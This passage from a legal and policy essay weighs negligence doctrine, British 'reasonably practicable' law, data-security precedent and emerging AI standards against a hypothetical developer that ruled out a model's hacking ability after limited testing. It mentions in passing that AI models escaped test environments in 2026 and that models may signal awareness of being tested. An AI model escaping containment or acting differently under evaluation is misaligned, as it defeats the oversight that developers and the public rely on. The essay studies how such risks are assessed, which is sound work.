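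The Washington Supreme Court used similar reasoning to overrule the uniform practice of a medical specialty. Barbara Helling first saw the defendants, two eye doctors, for nearsightedness in 1959. She returned many times in the 1960s with problems they blamed on her contact lenses. They first measured her eye pressure in October 1968, when she was 32. By then she had probably had glaucoma for at least ten years and had lost nearly all her peripheral vision. Experts for both sides agreed that eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease.

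Justice Hunter (1974), in *Helling v. Carey*, wrote that the glaucoma test was simple, harmless and relatively cheap, and that it would detect the disease without requiring anyone's judgment. He held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law, so a jury only had to decide how much they owed. He was plainly comparing a small burden with a terrible loss, though he did not mention *Carroll Towing* or put a price on either.

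He dealt less convincingly with the probability. He wrote that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as patients over 40. Doctors can't know in advance who that patient is, so the burden is the cost of testing all 25,000. If each test cost $10, finding one case would cost $250,000, plus further tests on healthy people with high eye pressure. Saving someone's sight may well be worth that, but the court needed to argue that it was.

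In *Physicians and Surgeons*, a critical note in the Washington Law Review, Peizer (1975) also doubted the court's medical reasoning. The eye-pressure test occasionally injured the cornea. Some people with high pressure did not have glaucoma, and a low reading did not rule it out. Peizer feared that doctors would have to give every patient every cheap and simple test, including blood counts and electrocardiograms, to avoid being sued. He added that courts had excused doctors for much larger risks, such as a drug with almost a 1 percent chance of a bad reaction. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because avoiding the larger risk might have meant doing without a useful drug, while preventing Helling's blindness would have taken one short test.

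Justice Utter agreed that the doctors should pay, but he thought it illogical for judges without medical training to call them careless. In his view the court was really imposing something close to strict liability. In 1975 the state legislature passed a law intended to nullify the decision by requiring patients to prove that the doctor had shown less skill, care and learning than others in the profession.

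Later research has not supported the court's confidence. *Primary Open-Angle Glaucoma* (2022), a statement by the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), an expert panel that assesses medical screening, found too little evidence to say whether the benefits of screening adults for glaucoma outweigh the harms. This doesn't prove the court wrong, and it casts as much doubt on the custom the doctors followed, since the panel considered people aged 40 and over, whom eye doctors already tested. But Hunter had found no disputed facts on negligence for a jury to consider, and almost fifty years later experts were still unsure whether screening does more good than harm.

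### A month of further elicitation

Larkfield skipped three weeks of further training. With another week to repeat the exercises, the work would take a month. Suppose the month costs $20 million, and the feared loss is an attack that shuts down many hospitals and companies at once and does $50 billion of damage. The month is worth its cost if

$20 million < (P₀ − P₁) × $50 billion,

which means that it must lower the probability of the attack by more than 0.0004, or 0.04 percentage points. That is one chance in 2,500.

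The month of testing lowers the risk only if three things are true. The model must be over the threshold despite the first results, the testing must reveal this, and releasing the model must lead to a loss that withholding it would have prevented. The third condition isn't met if criminals would have used another company's model anyway. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the reduction in risk. The table shows invented estimates from two experts.

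| Question | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that the model is over the threshold? | 2% | 20% |
| If it is, how likely is the month to reveal this? | 10% | 50% |
| How likely is it that releasing such a model causes a $50 billion loss that withholding it would prevent? | 0.5% | 5% |
| Reduction in probability | 0.001 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of the reduction | $500,000 | $250 million |

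The month costs forty times what it is worth on the optimist's figures, but it is worth more than twelve times its cost on the pessimist's. The experts differ by a factor of five or ten on each question, which is not much for events nobody has seen, but these differences multiply to a factor of 500.

The reviewer could combine the estimates. The month is worthwhile if the reviewer uses the ordinary average, about 0.25 points, but not if they use the geometric mean, the midpoint in proportional terms, which is about 0.022 points. The ordinary average is the right one for calculating an expected loss if the experts are equally likely to be right. For anyone unsure how likely each expert is to be right, the month is worthwhile if the pessimist has more than about an 8 percent chance. This threshold is useful, but two reviewers who put that chance at 5 percent and 10 percent would reach opposite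 verdicts, and the formula gives neither of them a reason to change that estimate.

### What is "reasonably practicable" in Britain

British safety law uses a similar comparison but favors precaution, and the company must justify leaving a precaution out. The leading case, Edwards v. National Coal Board (1949), concerned a mine worker who died when the side of an underground roadway fell on him. A 1911 statute required the owner to keep the roadway secure unless that was not "reasonably practicable". Under the Court of Appeal's test, as summarized in CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to prevent it, and escapes liability only by proving that this burden was grossly disproportionate to the risk.

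The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, still bases its guidance on that test. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* (ALARP means "as low as reasonably practicable") contrasts it with ordinary cost-benefit analysis, in which a company adopts a measure only if the benefits exceed the cost. Under the British test, the company must adopt it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefits. Spending £1 million to save five workers from bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but it would be proportionate to spend that much to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people.

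Under UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft in which a group of pipeline operators summarizes HSE's view, a company can leave out a measure if its cost divided by its benefit exceeds a "disproportion factor". HSE says the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what counts as gross disproportion, and it has no formula for this itself. Its nuclear inspectors took their rules of thumb from evidence HSE gave to an inquiry into the Sizewell B power station in 1987. They used a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

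HSE wrote this guidance for workplaces, so a reviewer of Larkfield would borrow its method rather than enforce British law. The next table applies the Hand formula and the two factors for public risk to the $20 million month.

| Reduction in probability | Value of the reduction | Cost divided by value | Hand formula | Factor of 2 | Factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 points | $500,000 | 40 | Not required | Not required | Not required |
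| 0.01 points | $5 million | 4 | Not required | Not required | Required |
| 0.03 points | $15 million | 1.3 | Not required | Required | Required |
| 0.5 points | $250 million | 0.08 | Required | Required | Required |

With a factor of 10, the month is required if it lowers the probability by at least 0.004 points, a tenth of the reduction needed under the Hand formula. The optimist and the pessimist still disagree. The burden of proof matters more than the factor. In an American negligence case, the hospital would have to prove that the month was worth its cost, and it might well fail if credible experts disagreed this much. Under the Edwards test, Larkfield would have to prove gross disproportion, and the optimist's estimate would not be enough unless Larkfield could also show why the pessimist was wrong.

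### When no good practice exists

HSE's inspectors rarely need these calculations, because they can usually compare a company's precautions with good practice. *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) defines good practice as standards for controlling risk that HSE has recognized as satisfying the law. These standards can come from government guidance, standards bodies or industry custom, but a custom becomes good practice only after HSE has considered the risks it leaves and the sacrifice it involves.

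HSE also warns its inspectors not to treat a precaution as required just because a few companies have adopted it. Under this approach, a hospital suing Larkfield could not rely on one unusually careful developer in the way that Hand relied on one careful tug owner. HSE lets a company replace a strict standard it set for itself with a lower one that the regulator accepts. That would help a developer that weakened its safety framework, but only if a regulator had accepted a lower standard.

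For a new technology with no relevant good practice, HSE tells companies to go back to "first principles". They should follow whatever existing good practice applies, then ask what else would reduce the risk. HSE presumes they will take those further measures, and they can drop one only after comparing the risk with the sacrifice it would require. Common sense is often enough for this comparison, but HSE suggests a formal cost-benefit analysis for unclear cases, particularly when a new technology could have serious consequences. HSE doesn't let a company rely on that analysis alone.

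Larkfield could follow some established practice, such as keeping the model on an isolated network during tests. It would then have to list the remaining ways to improve its rule-out, including the three weeks of training, longer runs and a comparison of its practice networks with real ones. It would need a reason for each one it skipped.

Where an accident could harm many people at once, HSE gives more weight to sound engineering and operating practice than to arguments that failure is improbable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* goes further for hazards whose nature and scale are very uncertain, such as the release of genetically modified organisms. For these hazards, regulators have often given the severity of the possible harm more weight than its probability. A reviewer who took this approach would give little weight to the optimist's 0.001 points, because that figure rests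 on three guesses. But ignoring probability altogether would let a reviewer demand any precaution by imagining a large enough loss.

### What does not depend on the probabilities

A reviewer can reach some conclusions that both the optimist and the pessimist would accept. Suppose Larkfield could repeat its forty exercises with a two-day limit and have staff read the transcripts for $100,000. This is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of a $50 billion loss by at least 0.0002 percentage points, or one chance in 500,000. The optimist thinks the whole month would lower it by five times as much. So even the optimist should favor the longer runs if they would reduce the risk by at least a fifth as much as the month would.

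Peizer's worry about endless medical tests applies here. A thousand precautions at $100,000 each would cost $100 million, and with a loss this large, almost any of them could look worthwhile alone. The marginal version of the formula helps because it counts only the risk that each precaution removes beyond what the others do. A second set of longer runs with the same tools would probably add little to the first. The reviewer should also expect some evidence that a precaution works, such as AISI's and Irregular's experiments with larger budgets, which support longer runs.

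Decision-makers also have a duty to gather information before deciding, even under uncertainty. In Edwards, the Coal Board had to prove that supports for the roadway at issue weren't worth their cost. It lost because its officials had never considered whether they could reasonably support that roadway, although they had already supported more than half of the others.

The Hand formula supports a similar duty, because finding out more is a precaution with its own cost and benefit. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 95 percent chance that the optimist is right. The expected reduction from the month is then about 0.026 points, worth $13 million, so Larkfield could reasonably skip it. But suppose a one-week pilot costing $1 million would first reveal which expert is right. There is a 5 percent chance that it would show the pessimist is right, in which case the month would bring a net benefit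 of $230 million. If Larkfield would otherwise skip the month, the pilot is therefore worth 5 percent of $230 million, or $11.5 million.

Larkfield would learn less from a real pilot, because a week of training might show whether the model's score rises but not how likely criminals are to cause a $50 billion loss. Even if that reduced the pilot's value by four-fifths, the pilot would still be worth more than twice its cost.

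HSE expects companies to vary the assumptions in their calculations and see whether the conclusion changes, especially when they argue that a further measure isn't needed. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, want AI developers to record how they made such trade-offs and why. Such a record would let a reviewer see whether Larkfield rejected the three weeks after some thought or never seriously considered them. The reviewer could also fault Larkfield for omitting easy checks, such as comparing its practice networks with real ones.

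### The cost of delay

The $20 million covers staff and computing, but a month's delay also keeps the model from people who would benefit from it. If those benefits are worth $80 million, the total burden is $100 million, and the delay has to lower the probability by 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.04 to be justified, which the pessimist would still expect it to do. Some delays also add risk. If hospitals would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own networks, a month without it leaves them exposed, and the reviewer has to subtract that added risk from the risk the delay removes.

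If customers buy a competitor's model during that month, Larkfield loses sales, but the public loses much less because those customers still get a model. If a reviewer counted all of Larkfield's lost revenue as a burden, almost any delay in a competitive industry would look unreasonable.

Britain's nuclear industry has complained for years about the cost of caution. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the government set up to review nuclear regulation, reported that many people in the industry wanted "reasonably practicable" reconsidered. It said the way companies and regulators interpret the term encourages risk aversion and adds cost and time. The taskforce's final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), came out in November 2025 with 47 recommendations, all of which the UK government has accepted in principle. One concerns gross disproportion, and Nail (2025),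 in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expects it to affect safety law well beyond nuclear power. HSE (2025) is revising its guidelines for inspectors but doesn't intend to change the principles of its framework for deciding which risks are tolerable.

These complaints are a good reason to count delay properly, but a weaker reason to drop the extra weight on safety, because a company can overspend on precautions out of fear of the regulator even when the test would not have required it.

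### Who can do the weighing

Utter's doubt about judges applies at least as strongly to AI. In Helling, the court had one fairly simple test to assess and still overestimated what the test could detect. A judge or jury in Larkfield's case would have to estimate how likely a month of training is to reveal a hidden ability, which specialists disagree about. They would also make that estimate after an attack, with hindsight. HSE at least has technical specialists who advise its inspectors.

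Courts have also had trouble turning this kind of weighing into fixed rules. Peizer recalls that in 1927 Justice Holmes tried to set a rule for drivers at railroad crossings: they must stop, look and listen, and perhaps get out of the car if the view is blocked. Seven years later Justice Cardozo pointed out that getting out could be useless or even dangerous, and he urged particular caution about rules not grounded in experience. A court that required every developer to train its models further before a rule-out would be taking the same risk, with much less experience of AI models than Holmes had of railroads.

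Reviewers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking the developer for its own estimates, with reasons, and then working out which ones would have to change to reverse the decision. If Larkfield had written down a 2 percent chance that its model was over the threshold, an outside evaluator could judge whether fifteen break-ins out of forty were compatible with so low a figure. That is still hard, but evaluators know much more about it than about the probability of a $50 billion attack. Larkfield would have an incentive to choose low numbers, so the reviewer should ask for estimates it made before it knew how much a delay would cost.

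The reviewer also has to count the whole loss, since a developer may not. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a company can't pay more in damages than it has, so tort law gives it no financial reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. If Larkfield had $5 billion, it could lose only $5 billion of the $50 billion the public faced. For the month to be worthwhile to Larkfield, it would have to lower the probability by 0.4 points, ten times the correct figure.

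Even a reviewer with good estimates might lack the authority to make the whole comparison. When HSE assessed nuclear power stations, it considered only what safeguards they needed and left Parliament to decide whether the benefits of nuclear power justified the risks. A reviewer of Larkfield could similarly judge whether a month of testing was worth $20 million without deciding whether anyone should build models that can break into hospitals.

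## How much weight courts give to published technical standards

Under the Hand formula, a judge or jury must estimate probabilities that specialists dispute. A technical standard could reduce that work, because its authors have already decided which precautions are worth taking. American courts often hear evidence about technical standards, but they rarely treat one as conclusive.

### A survey of 107 cases

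Hurwitz and Lu studied how courts use standards in lawsuits over technology. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability" and for the names of standards bodies. They read the results and kept the 107 cases with relevant discussion of standards. Many of these concern physical products, including ladders, forklifts and bicycle helmets.

Courts almost never treat compliance with a published technical standard as conclusive proof of due care, and they rarely treat noncompliance as enough by itself to prove a breach. In Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance (2022), a federal court in Georgia let jurors consider international machine standards as "one of the factors" in deciding whether the defendant had taken due care, but would not tell them that violating a standard was automatically a breach.

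The authors warn that the sample is not comprehensive, is too small for statistical analysis and mixes states with different rules. It also includes only reported opinions, and courts usually don't write one when an injured person decides not to sue, or a company settles, because of a standard. The survey is therefore better evidence of how judges treat standards than of how often standards affect who gets paid.

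Hurwitz also discloses in the article that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro helped to write it. He and a research assistant found and summarized the cases, and he outlined the parts on the survey and on AI. He then had the model look for further patterns in this material and write a first draft, which he revised. He told the model that at least one citation was wrong and asked it to find an example. At least one error remains in the published version. A footnote cites "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which combines two separate cases that the article discusses elsewhere. The main finding doesn't depend on any one citation, and it agrees with the American Law Institute's Restatement on defective products. Still, a lawyer should look up any case in the article before relying on it.

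### Seven questions about one certificate

Suppose a thief uses Larkfield's model to shut down a hospital's network, and it becomes clear that Larkfield was wrong to rule out this danger. The hospital sues, and Larkfield defends itself with a certificate, issued a year before the release, stating that it meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI risk within an organization. Hurwitz and Lu use their cases to identify seven questions a court is likely to ask about such a document.

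Whether a court would admit the certificate depends on the legal claim. In a negligence case, it probably would, as evidence of care. If the hospital claimed instead that the model was a defective product, admission would depend on the state. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in Sullivan v. Werner (2023) that a manufacturer can't defend a product's design by showing that it complied with industry standards, because the claim is about the product, not how carefully the manufacturer behaved. Courts also haven't settled whether an AI model that customers use over the internet is a product.

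The weight a court gives a standard depends on what it is offered to prove. Larkfield wants to prove that it was careful. Its certificate is fair evidence that it had procedures for finding and recording risks, but poor evidence that fifteen break-ins out of forty justified a rule-out. The certificate would help more against punitive damages, which courts generally refuse to award against a defendant that complied with relevant standards, because compliance suggests that the defendant did not consciously disregard the danger. The hospital could also use the certified procedures against Larkfield. If they required staff to check that practice tests resembled real conditions, Larkfield broke its own rule by never comparing its practice networks with real ones.

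**Who wrote it?** The court in Bhoodai trusted the machine standards partly because of how the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) develops standards. Larkfield's standard also comes from ISO. But in Fayerweather v. Menard (2003), a Wisconsin appeals court noted evidence that the committee that wrote a voluntary standard might not represent a broad cross-section of the people concerned. The hospital could ask how many members of the committee that wrote the AI standard worked for AI developers.

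The weight a standard gets depends partly on whether it applies to the defendant and the risk at issue. Several courts have refused to let plaintiffs use federal workplace safety rules against manufacturers, because those rules bind employers. Larkfield is the kind of organization its standard addresses, but the standard fits the risk poorly because it covers AI risk management in general and doesn't specify how to measure hacking ability or when to stop elicitation.

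A standard's weight can depend on whether it existed at the time. Larkfield's certificate did, but timing would matter more if a standards body later published a rule that developers must train a model further before ruling out a danger. In Fillingane v. Siemens (2002), the Mississippi Supreme Court held that a standard published in 1975 could not by itself show what an industry had known in 1974. But in Sappington v. Skyjack (2008), a federal appeals court let an expert use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. The hospital could likewise use the later rule to argue that Larkfield could have done the extra training, but not that Larkfield should have known it was necessary.

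Hurwitz and Lu were most surprised by how often an argument about a standard was really about what evidence the jury should hear. Federal judges must screen expert witnesses before they testify to a jury. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert must use a reliable method and apply it reliably to the facts. The Supreme Court told judges to check this for scientists in Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993) and extended the duty to engineers and other technical experts in Kumho Tire v. Carmichael (1999).

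In Milanowicz v. Raymond (2001), the court excluded an expert who had listed the relevant standards in his report but never applied them. Larkfield's expert could be excluded for the same reason if she described the certificate without explaining how the management system made the rule-out more reliable. The hospital's expert would have no accepted standard to apply, because none sets how much elicitation is enough. Courts usually let an expert testify without citing a standard and leave the jury to decide how much the omission matters. In Jaycox v. Terex (2021), the court took a similar view of an expert who relied on "equivalent" standards because none directly applied. The hospital's expert might therefore rely on AISI's experiments with larger computing budgets, if she could explain why they applied to Larkfield's model.

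A statute can make meeting a standard count as more than evidence. A Michigan statute shielded drug makers from liability, with a few exceptions, if federal regulators had approved the drug. Texas presumes that a vehicle's design is not at fault if it meets federal safety standards, but in Toyota v. Reavis (2021) the state's supreme court allowed a plaintiff to rebut that presumption with evidence that a standard was inadequate. Statutes can also help plaintiffs. Under a doctrine called negligence per se, violating a safety statute can establish breach without further argument if the statute was meant to prevent that kind of harm to that kind of person. Larkfield's certificate is only evidence unless a statute gives it such an effect in this kind of lawsuit.

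A jury would probably see the certificate, but the hospital could argue that Larkfield followed its procedures and still concluded more than its tests supported.

### Standards that come before accidents

Hurwitz and Lu think AI's position is historically unusual. In their account, a new technology usually spreads before anyone agrees how to make it safe. Courts judge the early accidents one at a time, or impose strict liability if the risks are poorly understood. As engineers learn from failures, trade groups and insurers write down the practices that work. Regulators may then make some of those practices compulsory.

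American courts in the mid-nineteenth century decided railroad accident cases without formal codes. The Master Car Builders' Association later developed standards for couplers, brakes and signals, and Congress began to put such requirements into law with the Safety Appliance Act of 1893. Car safety standards also took decades to develop. Manufacturers argued that seatbelts and airbags were impractical or unnecessary, while injured people replied that the technology was available. A 1966 statute led to federal safety standards, which courts came to treat as a baseline for reasonable design.

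Governments and companies are asking for AI standards while engineers still disagree about the risks and the methods. The authors concede that their general claim about timing is an intuition that future research could test. Their point about evidence would hold even if some other technology also began with standards. Like a young custom, an AI standard written before many rule-outs have gone wrong can't reflect much experience. If Larkfield's industry had agreed in 2024 that a one-hour test was enough, it would have been guessing.

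They predict that, at least in the near term, AI standards will enter lawsuits mainly as evidence and will not define what the law requires. Experts will use standards to explain what competent development looks like. Plaintiffs will use them to show that a precaution was feasible, and both sides will compare a company's conduct with the standards it said it followed. The role of standards could change if insurers, large customers or regulators start requiring particular ones. Courts might also be tempted to accept a widely recognized framework as good enough, because otherwise jurors would face a very open-ended question.

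The early cases fit the prediction but are weak tests of it. In Benavides v. Tesla, a fatal crash case, the judge let Tesla cite an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels, to show that its system required a driver's full attention. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million in August 2025, so the standard didn't protect the company, though its influence on the jury is unknown. In another case, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's death, and a judge let the main claims proceed in May 2025. The parties reportedly settled by January 2026. If developers keep settling, appeals courts will have few chances to decide how much weight AI standards should get.

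### Reasonable data security

In data security, the law demanded reasonable care before anyone had agreed what it involved. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, began ordering companies to improve their security in the early 2000s. Smith, then in charge of consumer protection at the FTC, wrote in *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020) that these orders used fairly standard language and typically required a "comprehensive information security program" and an outside assessment every two years.

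LabMD, a company that tested medical samples for cancer, challenged such an order. In 2005 someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. Tjoflat (2018) recounts in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* that the program exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people for most of a year. A security firm downloaded the file, tried to sell LabMD its services and, after LabMD refused, arranged for the FTC to get the file.

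In its 2013 complaint, the FTC listed measures that LabMD had failed to take, such as testing its network for weaknesses, training its staff, replacing operating systems that no longer received updates and stopping employees from installing programs they didn't need. It didn't cite a standard that LabMD had violated. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint because the FTC hadn't proved that the lapses harmed anyone or were likely to. The commissioners reversed that decision in 2016 and ordered LabMD to set up a reasonable security program.

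In June 2018 a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, threw out the FTC's order against LabMD. Bloomberg Law's *In Bellwether Data Security Case, 11th Cir. Rejects FTC Order* (2018) reported the court's objection that the FTC had told LabMD to overhaul its security but said "precious little about how this is to be accomplished". A company that disobeys such an order can face penalties, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2018) explains that the FTC would have needed clear and convincing evidence of a violation. The court thought the FTC could never prove by that standard that a practice was unreasonable.

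Tjoflat decided only whether the order was enforceable, and assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been negligent. Three years earlier, in FTC v. Wyndham, another appeals court had rejected a hotel company's complaint that it had no fair notice of what the law required. The court held that companies could tell from the statute that their conduct would be judged by weighing costs and benefits. The two cases suggest that a court can judge past conduct by a general standard of reasonableness, but that an order about future conduct has to be more specific. A regulator could fault Larkfield for unreasonable testing, but if it ordered the company to "elicit reasonably" next time, a court might refuse to enforce the order. The regulator would do better to require runs of at least two days and a record of whether the score was still rising at the end.

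The FTC drew a similar conclusion. In seven orders over the following year or so, it required measures tailored to each company's failings, including annual training, access controls, software updates and encryption, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Summarizes 2019 Changes to Data Security Orders*.

An injured party can also lose because standards are unclear. In Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies (2016), a customer sued a service provider after a data breach and lost before trial because the customer had offered no evidence of the precautions such providers ordinarily took. The hospital could lose the same way if it relied only on the fact that Larkfield was wrong.

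### The Sedona Conference's test

Even after these cases, lawyers had no agreed way to decide whether security was reasonable. The Sedona Conference, a nonprofit group of lawyers, judges and technical experts, reviewed court decisions, statutes and security industry frameworks in its *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021). It found that most statutes left each organization to work out what was reasonable, and that few frameworks explained how. California's attorney general had named 20 controls as a minimum in 2016, but this guidance wasn't binding, and the group thought a fixed list was too rigid.

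The group proposed a version of the Hand formula instead. Security is unreasonable if an additional or different control would have satisfied

B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂,

where B and P are Hand's burden and probability, and H is the size of the harm. The subscript 1 means the security the organization had, and 2 means the security it would have had with the new control. This resembles the marginal version of the formula, but it counts burdens and benefits for everyone affected. Suppose a control costs a clinic $50,000 and lowers the chance of a $4 million breach from 3 percent to 1 percent. It prevents $80,000 of expected harm, so leaving it out is unreasonable. If the control also delays patients' test results, at a cost to them of $40,000, the burden rises to $90,000 and the clinic may leave it out.

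Custom still matters under the test. An organization that omits a control its industry customarily uses has to justify the omission, for instance by showing that its own method works as well. Following custom carries less weight, for the reason Hand gave in The T.J. Hooper. The test also excludes risks that nobody could reasonably have known about at the time. A good design doesn't protect an organization whose staff carried it out badly, which would count against Larkfield's certificate.

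In response to the objection that people can invent whatever probabilities they need, the Sedona Conference points to the security profession's broad experience of estimating them and to several published methods for doing so. AI evaluators have much less experience, so the test would not settle the dispute between the optimist and the pessimist in Larkfield's case.

### Ohio's statutory defense

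In November 2018 Ohio took a different approach by creating a safe harbor, which protects a company from liability if it meets stated conditions. Perlov (2019), in *Ohio Law Provides Legal Safe Harbor for Compliant Cybersecurity Programs*, describes Ohio as the first state to offer companies this kind of incentive. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a company facing a tort claim that its poor security led to a data breach has a defense if it maintained and complied with a written security program that "reasonably conforms" to a framework named in the statute. The list includes documents from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, and from ISO and the Center for Internet Security. When one of these bodies revises its framework, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

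The law gives meaning to "reasonable" by referring to named industry frameworks. Locke Lord's *New Data Security Law* (2018) says the law implicitly recognizes that following certain industry norms amounts to reasonable security. But a company must still show that its program "reasonably" conforms, and the right scale for the program depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools. ZwillGen, a law firm, expected companies to have trouble proving that they qualified. It also noted that some of the named frameworks are stricter than others, so a company has little reason to choose a stricter one.

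"Reasonable" data security took most of two decades to acquire this much specific meaning. The FTC listed specific failures in its complaints and, later, specific measures in its orders. Courts added the comparison of costs and benefits, and Ohio took the rest from frameworks that security specialists had already written. Even in 2021, The Sedona Conference thought that the reported cases did not clearly define "reasonable."

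AI regulators could copy the FTC's method fairly soon, because evaluators already agree that some omissions are hard to excuse, such as testing a model's hacking ability without giving it ordinary tools. Copying Ohio would be riskier. Ohio's legislature could name frameworks that dealt with the danger at issue, the theft of personal data. But if a state gave the same protection to any developer with a certified AI management system, Larkfield might defeat the hospital's claim with a certificate that had almost nothing to do with Larkfield's mistake.

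## Which bodies are writing standards for AI risk evaluation

A certificate can help someone judge Larkfield's rule-out only if the underlying standard covers that decision. Process standards specify how a company should organize its work, such as who must approve a release and what records to keep. Test-method standards specify how evaluators should run a test and report the result. A standard could also set a level of acceptable risk. Standards bodies and government agencies have published several process standards for AI since 2023 and are now drafting test methods, but no public text sets such a level for frontier models.

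### Standards for managing risk

In December 2023, ISO and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on Larkfield's certificate. To earn a certificate, an organization must set its own criteria for separating acceptable AI risks from unacceptable ones, assess its systems against them and keep records. Larkfield could decide that twenty successful break-ins in forty attempts would be too many, record that its model succeeded fifteen times, and comply. A certifier might ask why Larkfield chose twenty but wouldn't find a better number in the standard. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, adapts ISO's general advice on risk management to AI. It contains only guidance, not requirements, so a company can't earn a certificate for following it.

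NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document from January 2023, divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. It "does not prescribe risk tolerance." The Trump administration has planned a revision, but an unsigned web guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, reported finding no draft as of April 2026.

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is closer to Larkfield's problem because it concerns people who use capable models to do harm. It is a second public draft of voluntary advice. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asked for five changes in the final version, the first of which concerned risk thresholds.

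JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, writes standards to support the EU AI Act. It has finished one on quality management, EN 18286, which covers how an AI provider should set up and improve its internal controls. Good controls of this kind don't guarantee that a company will interpret the results of a hacking test correctly.

The committee's risk management standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is still a draft. It would make providers set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels." A reviewer would get more help from its requirements that providers consider foreseeable misuse, including deliberate misuse, and write a test plan. Under the misuse requirement, Larkfield couldn't answer the hospital by saying that it never intended its model for burglars. The public comment period in Germany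 ends on November 11, 2026, according to the German standards body's page on the draft (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

American agencies have also responded to the escapes from test environments during 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents, from monitoring for unexpected activity to notifying the government. A reviewer could use them to judge how well a developer contained a model during a test, but they don't cover how to interpret the test result.

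### Drafts on how to test

NIST's guidance on testing frontier models comes mostly from a center that has changed its name twice. It was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "superintelligence", or SI, in place of AI (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026). The center is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its documents about "SI" cover the same technology as its older ones about AI.

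In January 2026 the center released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on benchmark tests. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge." In it, the center asks readers which of the draft's practices are established and which are emerging. This gives some support to premise 3 of the argument against meaningful review, because the center had tested frontier models with leading American developers and still needed to ask the field what its accepted practices were.

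Nine countries and the EU belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which tries to agree on methods for testing models. In July 2026 it published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which gives advice for outside evaluators. Much of the advice is specific enough for a reviewer to check. Evaluators should record which settings they tried and discarded, state whether the model's safeguards were on, run each test item several times, read transcripts, and report results with a margin of error. They should also report when a model mentions that it may be in a test.

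The network also advises evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on one set of test items and take the final score from another, so that they don't tailor their setup to the test and report a score that is too high. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the items for adjustment and the rest for the final score, though it calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says the number of items matters more. A developer trying to rule out a danger worries instead about a score that is too low. If Larkfield divided its forty exercises this way, only eight to twelve would count toward the final score. Even if the model failed ten out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Larkfield would need to build more exercises to follow the advice and still support ruling out the danger.

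The guide's scope limits its use in Larkfield's case. It excludes tests of AI agents, which is what Larkfield ran, though the International Network says many of the guide's practices apply to them. It also excludes studies of how much a model helps a person, and Larkfield's threshold concerns an unskilled person using the model. Finally, it doesn't cover how to interpret results, and the main dispute is over what fifteen successes mean.

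NIST has begun to work on evaluating uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without it. Its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft, SP 2400-801, on November 24, with comments due by February 22. A finished standard on uplift would fit Larkfield's threshold better than forty exercises in which the model works alone.

NIST researchers Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) have also used statistical models to measure the uncertainty in a benchmark score and separate its sources, including differences in difficulty between test items. If Larkfield's forty exercises were a random sample of similar exercises, fifteen successes would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 24 to 53 percent for the success rate. Some of that uncertainty comes from which exercises the testers built, and some from random variation between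 attempts at the same exercise. Larkfield could separate the two by running each exercise several times.

### Article 40 and the Code of Practice

A standard has more legal force in the EU than in most American lawsuits. CEN and CENELEC can write a harmonised standard at the European Commission's request, and it takes legal effect once the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, anyone who follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, so authorities presume that they meet the corresponding legal requirements unless someone shows otherwise. The Council of the EU's *Complying with AI Act requirements* (2025) describes this as a right to presume that a system meets the Act's requirements.

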